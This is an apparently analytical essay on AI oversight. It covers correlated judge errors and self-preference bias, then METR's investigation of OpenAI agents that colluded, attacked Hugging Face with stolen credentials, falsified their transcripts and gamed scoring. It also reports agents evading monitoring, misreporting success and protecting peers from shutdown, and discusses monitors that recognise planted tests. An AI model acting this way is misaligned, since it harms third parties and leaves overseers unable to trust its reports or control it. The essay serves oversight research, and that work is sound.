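Developers already use judges from other companies, with varying success. *User as Code* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash both wrote and graded the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 then graded all 7,700 again. The two judges agreed almost perfectly on one of the two test sets, and the rankings stayed the same on both. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of judge did not determine the rankings, but it doesn't show that the grades were right, because both judges could have accepted the same wrong answers.

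To check the Claude graders it uses to measure political even-handedness, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5's grades differed most from Claude's on answers from Meta's Llama 4, so staff read those answers to find out why. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The graders had interpreted the standard differently, and a person could decide which interpretation to use.

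### Why accuracy can matter more than diversity

A different judge may be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of its independence. In the example with error rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of 0.36 produced 2.9% false agreement. Replacing the second model with one from another company could reduce the correlation to 0.26, but if the replacement accepted 8% of false claims instead of 5%, false agreement would still be 2.9%. Halving the second model's error rate to 2.5% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce false agreement to 1.9%.

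Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with the models' own outputs. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, false agreement was 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for one type of probe. Almost all of the improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. An overseer who reaches a language model through a company's servers usually can't use probes, but can still choose a more accurate model.

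More capable judges also tend to be less sensitive to irrelevant details. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed the smallest judge's verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the stronger MiniMax judges.

In Kohli's study, the best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and clearly beat it on the others. But finding the best judge required knowing the right answers. An overseer without those answers might choose badly, and a panel at least avoids depending entirely on one bad choice.

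### What contradiction checks catch

An overseer can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers by asking models about a claim and its opposite. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error.

The check misses what the researchers call a shared flip, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers are consistent, so they look the same as agreement on the truth. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of these they also accept the true claim, so the check proves that false agreement is at least 6%. It misses the other 4, which are shared flips.

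In the models' outputs, the check found between 30% and 78% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset, after the researchers removed the tendency to say yes. For probes, it found between 5% and 77%. A tool trained to give consistent answers will rarely contradict itself, so its remaining errors will mostly be flips. If a supplier makes its judge more consistent but no more accurate, the overseer will see fewer warnings even though the judge makes just as many errors.

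In a cheating investigation, the two questions could be whether an agent followed a rule and whether it broke the rule. The overseer must word them so that the correct answer to exactly one is yes. If the rule didn't apply to the task, or the agent followed only part of it, answers that seem contradictory may both be correct.

Low confidence is another useful warning sign. Gorbett and colleagues examined claims that two probes both accepted. About 23% were false in the tenth where the probes were least certain, compared with 10% overall. An overseer who can check only some of the agreed answers should therefore start with the uncertain ones, though this won't catch mistakes that both models make with confidence.

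### Models that judge their own answers

Overseers sometimes use a judge from the same company as the system under test. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, used an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. Such a judge may favour itself or related models. Researchers call this bias self-preference, and it is harder to measure than it seems.

A strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified. Harmful self-preference, in which a model chose its own wrong answer over a right one, was most common on questions that the model answered badly.

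Even this may not be favouritism, because a judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, authorship couldn't be the reason. On average, the judge's difficulty with the question explained about 90% of the measured self-preference.

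The remaining bias was larger in some models. In one test, Qwen2.5-32B chose its own worse answer 22% of the time, and about 12 percentage points of bias remained after the correction. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted even under marking schemes with specific criteria, and was strongest when the judge recognised an answer as its own. So the early studies probably exaggerated self-preference, but an overseer can't assume that it is zero.

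A larger bias appears when a model reviews something it has just done. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write code or use tools such as email, then rate the risk or correctness of their own actions. They requested some ratings in the same conversation as the action and others in a new conversation with the action copied in.

The models were more lenient in the original conversation than in a new one. In one test, working code received a higher rating than faulty code 99% of the time in a new conversation, but only 89% of the time when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another, the researchers hid instructions in a project to make the model write insecure code, and a model was up to five times more likely to approve such code in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak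 of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one.

Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference, so a test that only changes the author's name could miss the problem. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model's ratings differed by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when a label said Claude had written a transcript. This result is reassuring about labels, but it doesn't rule out the leniency Khullar and colleagues found.

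The bias was also much weaker when a model rated another model's work, even if the conversation made the work look like the rater's own. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well it works. The overseer can largely avoid the bias by copying the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating, which takes a little more computing.

Khullar and colleagues don't think these models were scheming to protect themselves. But the effect on an overseer would be similar, since the monitor lets bad actions through because they are its own.

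### Checking the judge against ground truth

The most reliable way to find shared errors is to have people grade a sample of the answers and compare their grades with the judge's. Kim and colleagues recommend doing this separately for every combination of judge and tested system, which is expensive but makes sense.

For example, suppose two systems each answer 80% of questions correctly. The judge accepts 95% of the right answers from both. It accepts 30% of the first system's wrong answers and 50% of the second's, because it shares more errors with the second. Their scores are

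first system: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 30% = 82%

second system: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 50% = 86%

The second system looks better only because the judge is more likely to miss its mistakes. If people have measured these acceptance rates on a sample, the overseer can correct the scores:

true accuracy = (judge's score − share of wrong answers accepted) / (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

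For the second system this is (86 − 50) / (95 − 50), or 80%, the same as for the first. If the overseer used the first system's rates for both, the second would appear to be 86% accurate.

Human marks can also help determine which judges deserve more weight. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle risks to children, combines three judge models, using human marks to set their weights. The weighted result agreed with people better than a simple average did. The comparison of the tested models stayed much the same with either method, so weighting the judges this way may matter more for individual verdicts than for a ranking.

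Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the judge is no more capable than the system under test, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half. Overseers of the most capable AI systems will often face this limit, because no more capable judge exists.

Calibration also can't reveal a mistake that the human markers share with the judge, because it counts their agreement as a success.

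### From fixed questions to current AI systems

Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, because researchers need those answers to count errors. Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims and open-weight models, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. An overseer may instead ask a much stronger model to spend several minutes studying a long transcript. Checking can also be easier than answering; for example, a judge that can run a piece of code may catch a mistake it would have made itself.

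But there are also reasons to expect errors to be more correlated in real oversight. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more alike when one model judges another model's text. More reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce the correlation. When Kohli had the nine judges reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent systems. It tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a difficult test, the average error correlation was 0.402 for models from the same family and 0.380 for models from different families. On an easier mix of questions, the averages were 0.528 and 0.459. Choosing a model from another company therefore reduced the correlation even less than it did for the open-weight models in Gorbett and colleagues' study.

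Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, and all of them failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A few of these could be mistakes in the answer key. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, all 67 should have failed together on only about 2%. Chen compares this with the statistical models behind CDOs, which also underestimated how often everything fails at once. An overseer that knows only the average correlation between its judges could make the same mistake.

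None of these studies tested models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1. Newer judges probably make fewer errors and so falsely agree less often. According to the formula, if two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement by about a sixth. If they each accept only 1%, the same change reduces it by more than a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.27%, because very little of the overlap is then due to chance. Diversity may therefore help more with better judges than the results from open-weight models suggest. Its effect would also be harder to measure, since even 1,000 claims known to be false would produce only three or four false agreements.

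## METR's use of an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents

Investigators of a real incident have no answer key for checking a language model's work, and they may have few tools to choose from. In August 2026, the evaluator METR published an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. An OpenAI language model did most of the reading for the investigation, and some of the agents had run on the same model.

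The break-in happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Their written reasoning was largely about fooling the test's automatic scoring, and most attacked Hugging Face to find out how the scoring worked. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the attacking agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, ran about 5%. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack, and it disclosed the incident the next day.

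### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between late July and mid-August, according to their paper *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them as a contractor. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

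OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. At six hours a novel, one person would need about 30 working years to read them.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to what they call analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often managed further agents of their own. For a typical question, such as whether any agent had tried to deceive people, the work had three steps:

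1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a sample of the others, looked up more detail in some transcripts, and wrote a report with its conclusions and the best examples.
3. The investigators read the report and checked some of the excerpts.

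The investigators searched the full set of transcripts this way for twelve kinds of behaviour. They therefore saw mainly material that the same language model had selected in two rounds. Even after this selection, the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and for three of the twelve searches the investigators had no time to use much of the final analysis. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript work, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for poor AI-generated content.

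### Errors that took time to notice

Wijk and colleagues discovered several of the analysis agents' mistakes late and expect that others remain. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Missed evidence was probably a bigger problem than invented evidence. For example, a search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten cases. The investigators established that only three to six were real, but they could not tell how many real cases the search had missed.

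In the most serious known miss, an early search for deception failed to detect that some of OpenAI's agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. Cotra (2026) recalled in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the investigators discovered the agents' efforts to manipulate their records only on the second-to-last day. A search designed to detect this manipulation then found false entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The false entries the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, and better ones would have been harder to spot.

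One case allows an estimate of how much the tool missed. During the second visit, an analysis agent tried to find out who had written 15 messages about the attack. It identified who wrote three of them from the transcripts available at the time. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and identified who wrote six, so the tool had missed half of what it could have found. The investigators' conclusion was still right, because most of the activity was missing from those transcripts either way.

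Results also depended on how GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted a question. In the final search, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

The work was more reliable where the investigators could check it against known answers. The transcripts did not show when each action happened, so the analysis agents helped build a method that estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimating each one. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions as a further check. The investigators knew, and could report, that estimates could still be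 hours off where a transcript contained few known times. They had no similar test for whether GPT-5.6 Sol had judged an agent's motives correctly.

### Approval from the other attackers

An agent's transcript contains the agent's own explanation of what it is doing. Wijk and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted this explanation uncritically, and they worry that this made their published account too charitable.

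In the investigators' main example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code. The agent labelled the change "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge", which would look like a routine test to an engineer. The analysis agent that reported the case did not make clear that the change was malicious and the label deceptive, and the investigators considered its report substantially misleading.

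They then had another analysis agent review the case. It wrote that the first one might have overstated the concern, because the attacking agent had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might have had the owner's approval too. "The board" was the message board, so the approval came from other agents in the same unauthorised group. Albergotti compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers had approved the job.

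The second opinion made the finding less accurate. An overseer who treated it as an independent check would have recorded the case as even less serious than the first report suggested.

A milder interpretation can also be correct. Another agent had written that a different method would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent concluded that this meant less suspicious to a web service that automatically rejected suspicious content, not to a person. If that is right, the case did not belong in a search for attempts to deceive humans. Reviewers can only tell whether a milder interpretation is correct or just excuses the behavior by reading the surrounding transcript.

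This bias matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans, which relies heavily on an analysis agent's report. An agent that reads charitably would tend to leave out the cases that contradict this finding. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that much clearer examples exist. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because OpenAI almost certainly used AI to help review millions of runs, and the METR investigation had informed its analysis.

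Adopting the agents' perspective could also make the incident look more dramatic. The agents often wrote about their joint projects with great excitement, and the investigators suspect that the analysis agents' reports exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those projects were.

### Whether the tool misled the investigators

GPT-5.6 Sol was among the systems under investigation. It ran the agents in 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger of the two overlapping sets. The analysis agents had no memory of those runs, but they used the same language model.

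Wijk and colleagues write that they could not rule out deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have made it more likely to side with those agents again. The investigators noticed no specific lie in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected one.

The lack of a known lie is only weak reassurance, because an agent could write the same report whether it was interpreting the evidence charitably or deliberately understating it. In the stolen-credentials example, the investigators had no specific evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose. Greenblatt adds that they had no strong reason to expect the analysis agents to sabotage the work.

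Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, imagined a sneakier language model that reads all the messages and reports finding nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly did not do this, since its searches identified the roughly 700 attackers and the 96 altered transcripts. But a tool could report most of the misconduct and still leave out the worst of it, and the investigators had no good way to rule that out.

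Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards their own actions. That leniency probably explains little here, because the analysis agents worked in separate conversations and mostly read another model's transcripts.

### Why spot checks were hard

The investigators tried to compare samples of the tool's results with the originals, but both were hard to read. For example, the first message on the main message board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent was asking for ideas because it had concluded that its task was impossible, since no other part of the program used ("consumed") the output of the flaw it was supposed to exploit. A reader could learn this only from the agent's transcript, and many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process).

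The analysis agents' reports were also often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Greenblatt says the investigators tried to make the agents set out their arguments and evidence clearly enough to check, and that they manually checked the most important claims as best they could. But they relied largely on the same reports to learn which claims were important. This kind of check can show that a reported event didn't happen, but it will rarely uncover one that the agents left out.

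The investigators also read some randomly selected parts of the transcripts, but probably too few to catch a rare event.

### How OpenAI's decisions affected reliance on the tool

OpenAI decided how much time the investigators had, what they could see and which of its models they could use. Several of these decisions made them more dependent on GPT-5.6 Sol or made its work harder to check:

| What OpenAI controlled | Effect on the use of GPT-5.6 Sol |
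| --- | --- |
| Time on site | Six days left little time to read transcripts directly |
| Transcripts | On the first two visits, the tool could search at most about 285 transcripts, with roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| Processing speed | On the first visit, the investigators had many questions checked against only 10 to 30 transcripts. OpenAI later raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute |
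| Safety filters | Filters against misuse for hacking interfered with the analysis until OpenAI switched them off |
| The main research model | OpenAI had deactivated it, so the investigators could not test an interpretation by running its agents again |
| Publication | OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. For the rest, readers have to trust a paraphrase |

The limited data makes it harder to judge the tool. Greenblatt says the investigators learned about the false commands, the main coordinating agent and the broad structure of the projects only on the third visit, when OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have found evidence in files it did not have, so the late discoveries were not all failures of the tool.

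The investigators depended on the tool even more when they were away from OpenAI's offices. They added an account of an agent that seemed to agree to sacrifice its own task for the group. The analysis agent's notes did not make clear whether that agent had gone through with it, and the investigators could no longer check.

The agreed period also ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July. OpenAI reports that agents had taken over more of its systems by 19 July, so they could have altered messages before GPT-5.6 Sol read them. The investigators think this is unlikely because they saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing a message during the agreed period.

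OpenAI extended the investigation twice and provided much more data when the investigators asked for it. The investigators call its cooperation a strong precedent. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions. This concern is separate from the use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could have softened the published account in the same direction.

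Wijk and colleagues do not say whether they could have used another company's language model. OpenAI may well have objected to sending its agents' private reasoning to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem. That model might have made many of the same mistakes, but it would not have been one of the systems under investigation.

### The case for using it anyway

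The investigators say a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. This seems right, and more time would not have changed it much, since even 30 people would have needed about a year to read all the transcripts once. But with more time, people could have read a larger sample and compared it with the tool's results, so the six-day limit is a better excuse for how little they checked those results than for using AI.

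The investigators got somewhat better results by revising their prompts as they went, and they think different prompts could partly fix many of the problems. But they believe a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors.

The investigators also found it useful to run several overlapping searches. When they searched for agents that had tried to delete messages, they found another communication channel that their search for such channels had missed. Sloan argues that people think of new questions as they read documents, whereas a language model only answers the questions it is given. The investigators' experience partly supports him. When they had an analysis agent look for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some good examples of conflict between agents.

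Albergotti concludes that using AI to keep other AI under control got a real-world test and "came up short", which seems too harsh for this investigation. With the tool's help, three people reconstructed most of a very complicated incident, including the agents' motive, which Cotra had first assumed was to steal answer keys. The criticism fits better where the investigators had to rely on the tool's judgement, such as on whether an agent had meant to deceive someone.

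The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, and Greenblatt worries that the difficulty of understanding such incidents is growing faster than AI's ability to help. This is his impression from one investigation, but he points out that this incident was easier in some ways than future ones may be, because the agents reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may be becoming too complex for people to audit directly.

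### A bank inspector with the same problem

METR's situation is much like that of a bank inspector who has 1,300 loan files and uses the bank's own risk model to decide which to read. The bank chooses which files to hand over, benefits if she finds little, and can object if she wants to publish confidential details. Its risk model may contain mistakes that she doesn't notice, as Moody's model for debt obligations did. If the model rates a bad loan as safe, she may never read the file.

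Some of the errors would be different, though. A risk model can leave out data or calculate the wrong default probability, but it can't invent a difference between two sets of loans and describe it convincingly. It will normally repeat a mistake when given the same file, so a specialist can trace the mistake through the calculation.

The risk model could not have produced the charitable interpretations. If a borrower hid a debt and explained in a letter that his business partners had agreed to it, the model would have no field for this excuse. A loan officer who read the letter might be persuaded and overrule the model's result, as officers at the German banks could. The inspector would therefore have to watch for sympathy in the people using the model, but not in the model itself.

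The inspector has good reason to distrust the people who built the bank's risk model, and METR had a similar reason to be careful with a tool from OpenAI. But unlike METR, she would not have to ask whether the model had taken part in the conduct she was investigating.

She also would not have to ask whether the risk model was lying to her. A risk model can give a misleading result because someone fed it false data or changed the formula, as JPMorgan's managers changed their risk measure. She could then look for that person and ask why. But GPT-5.6 Sol might have misled the investigators without anyone at OpenAI intending or knowing it.

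METR could not have avoided these problems by using a simpler tool for the whole job. Sloan compares language models with the pantograph, an old drawing instrument that copies a picture at a different size and is simple, predictable and easy to inspect. The investigators did use some tools of this kind, sorting the messages into types with fixed text patterns and selecting most of the transcripts with a simple text search. These rules can count messages and find every transcript that mentions the message board, but they can't establish why an agent joined the attack, which was one of the questions the investigators had agreed to answer. Answering it required a tool that could follow an agent's reasoning, and that reasoning can also mislead the tool.

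## Volkswagen's test-detecting software and the question of strategic tools

METR could not rule out that its tool had deceived it on purpose. Companies have used ordinary software to deceive regulators before, most famously in Volkswagen's diesel cars. That software was part of the product being tested rather than a tool the regulator used, but it let the cars pass official tests for years while they polluted far more on the road.

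### How the software recognised a test

Regulators measure a new car's emissions on rollers, so the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main American one lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, with frequent stops. Using the same profile for every car makes the test fair, but it also lets carmakers know exactly what a test looks like.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed how Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The engine's control unit tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started and compared that distance with upper and lower limits for each moment of a known test. If the distance didn't fit any of the stored tests, the software turned down some of the emission controls. Later versions stored seven tests.

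Volkswagen had a practical reason to do this. Cutting nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, produces more soot, which wears out the car's filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

### Three cars on Californian roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions in real traffic. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes. A later presentation by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), identifies the cars:

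| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the US limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than 40% of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on a hilly route (about 10 times) | Not part of the laboratory comparison |

A gap between road and laboratory emissions does not prove cheating. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, said of a later study that a gap of three to four times over a whole trip would not surprise him (WVU Today, 2017). The BMW's equipment may simply have reached its limits on the hills. But the Volkswagens passed easily in the laboratory and failed on all five routes, by much more than Carder would have expected.

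The team did not accuse anyone, and it warned against drawing conclusions about other cars from only three. California's regulator investigated further, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating. Fortune (2016) reports that the company admitted installing test-detecting software in more than 11 million cars. The university had received about $69,000 for the project, roughly a third of what it had proposed, and CAFEE says luck played a major role.

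### The code and the convictions

Once researchers knew what to look for, they could find the strategy in the code. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the engine software for the comparison between distance and time, and it found a possible cheating function in 406. They also had technical documents, leaked to car enthusiasts, that gave the function the harmless name "acoustic condition". They found strong evidence that the supplier Bosch had created the function and Volkswagen had switched it on.

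Four versions of the software, apparently released in December 2014, also checked whether anyone had turned the steering wheel, which a driver testing a car on rollers has no need to do. California was already investigating by then. The software could not have added this check by itself, so someone must have decided to add it.

In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reported that Jens Hadler, who had led diesel engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden received two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences of 15 and 10 months. dpa-AFX's *Urteil gegen Ex-VW-Manager* (2025) reported that Jelden's lawyer called the verdict wrong and announced an appeal.

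The court had separated the case of former chief executive Martin Winterkorn because his lawyers said he was too ill to appear, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* (2025). By then the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €33 billion. Another trial, with six defendants, opened in Braunschweig in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

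### Error, bias and strategy

Volkswagen's software behaved differently during tests because people designed it to. An oversight tool would itself be strategic if it adjusted its output according to the effects it predicted that output would have, without anyone having designed it to do so.

A strategic tool's results change with their consequences, much as banks' risk estimates fell when the banks were short of capital. Errors and biases do not depend on consequences. A tool that misses a cheating agent because the transcript is long would miss it whether or not a flag led to a penalty, and a biased tool's results lean in one direction regardless of what follows. A strategic tool would need some information about the consequences, such as who is under investigation or whether anyone will check its work, but it would not need to be conscious or hostile. It might even play down a fault because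 it predicted that officials would overreact.

An overseer could look for strategy by keeping the evidence the same and changing what the tool knows about the consequences. Here is an invented example with 100 transcripts, all of which contain cheating:

| | Flags when told nothing | Flags when told that a flag will shut the agent down | Flags when also told that staff will reread everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
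| Tool that makes errors | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Tool with a lenient bias | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Strategic tool | 80 | 50 | 80 |

The drop to 50 would not prove strategy, because people also want stronger evidence before they impose a severe penalty. The return to 80 would be more suspicious, since the penalty is the same and only the chance of being caught has changed. But the tool may read more carefully when it expects a check. The overseer could repeat the test with cheating so obvious that careful reading makes no difference.

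A supplier could also train its language model to judge the supplier's own products leniently. People would then have devised the strategy, as they did at Volkswagen. But investigators could not search for it in the same way, because training would have spread the preference across billions of weights, leaving nothing like Volkswagen's stored speed profile to find.

### Cheating rates and test recognition

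Most of the evidence concerns AI agents that cheat on their own tasks, not tools that misreport on other AIs. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 language models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, the highest rate of the 20. Even models from the same company can differ widely.

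Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should have respected. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that one agent, which had to free up space on a shared system, deleted a large file another team was using.

These rates also depend on the test and on how thoroughly someone checks the results. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs on a set of hacking exercises, while an earlier study found it in 3.4%. The strictest instructions reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although cheating increased in four of the 22 models under some instructions.

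An agent's peers can also influence whether it cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that 94% of agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. An oversight tool that checks transcripts for cheating is constantly exposed to such examples, but the effect may not carry over because the tool isn't trying to solve the same task as the agents.

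An oversight tool with these habits might read 50 of 1,000 transcripts and report that it had read them all. That failure seems more likely than the tool siding with the AI system under investigation, and it can happen without the tool favoring anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it analysed, with no clear link to how capable the model was. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive, and that some models may have misunderstood the rules. But when AISI asked the models about their behaviour, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they often didn't mention it in their reasoning. An overseer therefore can't depend on questioning a tool or reading its reasoning to detect cheating.

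Since 2025, developers have also reported that language models sometimes remark during a test that it looks like a test. Recognising a test is not strategic in itself, but it becomes a problem if the model behaves differently as a result. OpenAI's agents came close to this in July 2026. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked on falsifying their own transcripts because they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had solved their tasks. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight language models acted to protect other AI models from shutdown, including by making deliberate errors and by pretending to comply only when they expected monitoring.

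### How far the evidence reaches

One objection is that researchers design many of these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models through such a stress test, and some blackmailed officials or leaked secrets. The company said it had not seen this behaviour in real-world use of Claude, according to Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026).

Evidence now comes from ordinary use too. Rogelberg cites a report in which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found 698 cases of deceptive or otherwise unwanted behaviour in 180,000 transcripts, or about 0.4%. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents made severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% of the sessions and severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. Some falsely claimed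 that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

This counters the claim that AI agents deceive only in artificial tests. It doesn't show that an oversight tool would also deceive, because the coding agents were reporting on their own work. A judge model that grades another system has a less obvious reason to lie.

Role-play is another possible explanation. Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, including stories about rebellious machines, and a dramatic scenario may prompt one to continue the story. A false report is a problem for the overseer whatever its cause, but knowing the cause helps predict when it will happen. A tool that misreports only in dramatic situations is probably safe for reviewing bank prospectuses, but may not be for reviewing transcripts of AI agents plotting together. Role-play seems a poor explanation for the cheating that Kouremetis found, much of which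 consisted of looking up published answers.

The best objection is that there seems to be no confirmed case of a deployed oversight tool misreporting on purpose. Such a case could easily pass for an error, and Volkswagen's software was in cars for years before anyone exposed it, but this reasoning would justify suspicion of any tool, however well it behaved. Researchers have repeatedly measured errors and biases in oversight tools, while strategic misreporting is, for now, a possibility worth testing for. An overseer with a small budget should probably worry about errors and biases first, though some tests can reveal all three problems.

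### Planted cases as a road test

The road test exposed Volkswagen because independent testers measured the pollution directly, in conditions that the software did not detect as a test. For an AI tool, the closest equivalent is a planted case, a file with a known answer that the overseer mixes in with ordinary work. Staff could edit cheating into 100 real transcripts, hide them among several thousand others and count how many the tool flags. AISI similarly checked its AI monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, though it did not describe hiding them in ordinary work.

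Planted cases fail if the tool can recognise them. Suppose a tool misses 10% of the cheating in cases that it takes for tests and 40% in cases that it takes for real. If it recognises a share r of the planted cases, the overseer will measure a miss rate of

r × 10% + (1 − r) × 40%

| Share of planted cases recognised | Miss rate the overseer measures | Miss rate in real work |
| --- | --- | --- |
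| None | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 25% | 40% |
| 90% | 13% | 40% |
| All | 10% | 40% |

The table assumes that the tool never mistakes real work for a test. In the last row, the overseer is in the same position as a regulator who tested Volkswagens only on rollers.

Planted cases can be recognizable, for example because the cheating is too obvious, the names sound invented, or the transcript is unusually short. Editing real transcripts is therefore better than writing new ones. Confirmed cases of real cheating, with the names changed, are also a good source, although they leave out anything staff failed to notice. The overseer also has to keep the cases secret, as Gray Swan does with its test items.

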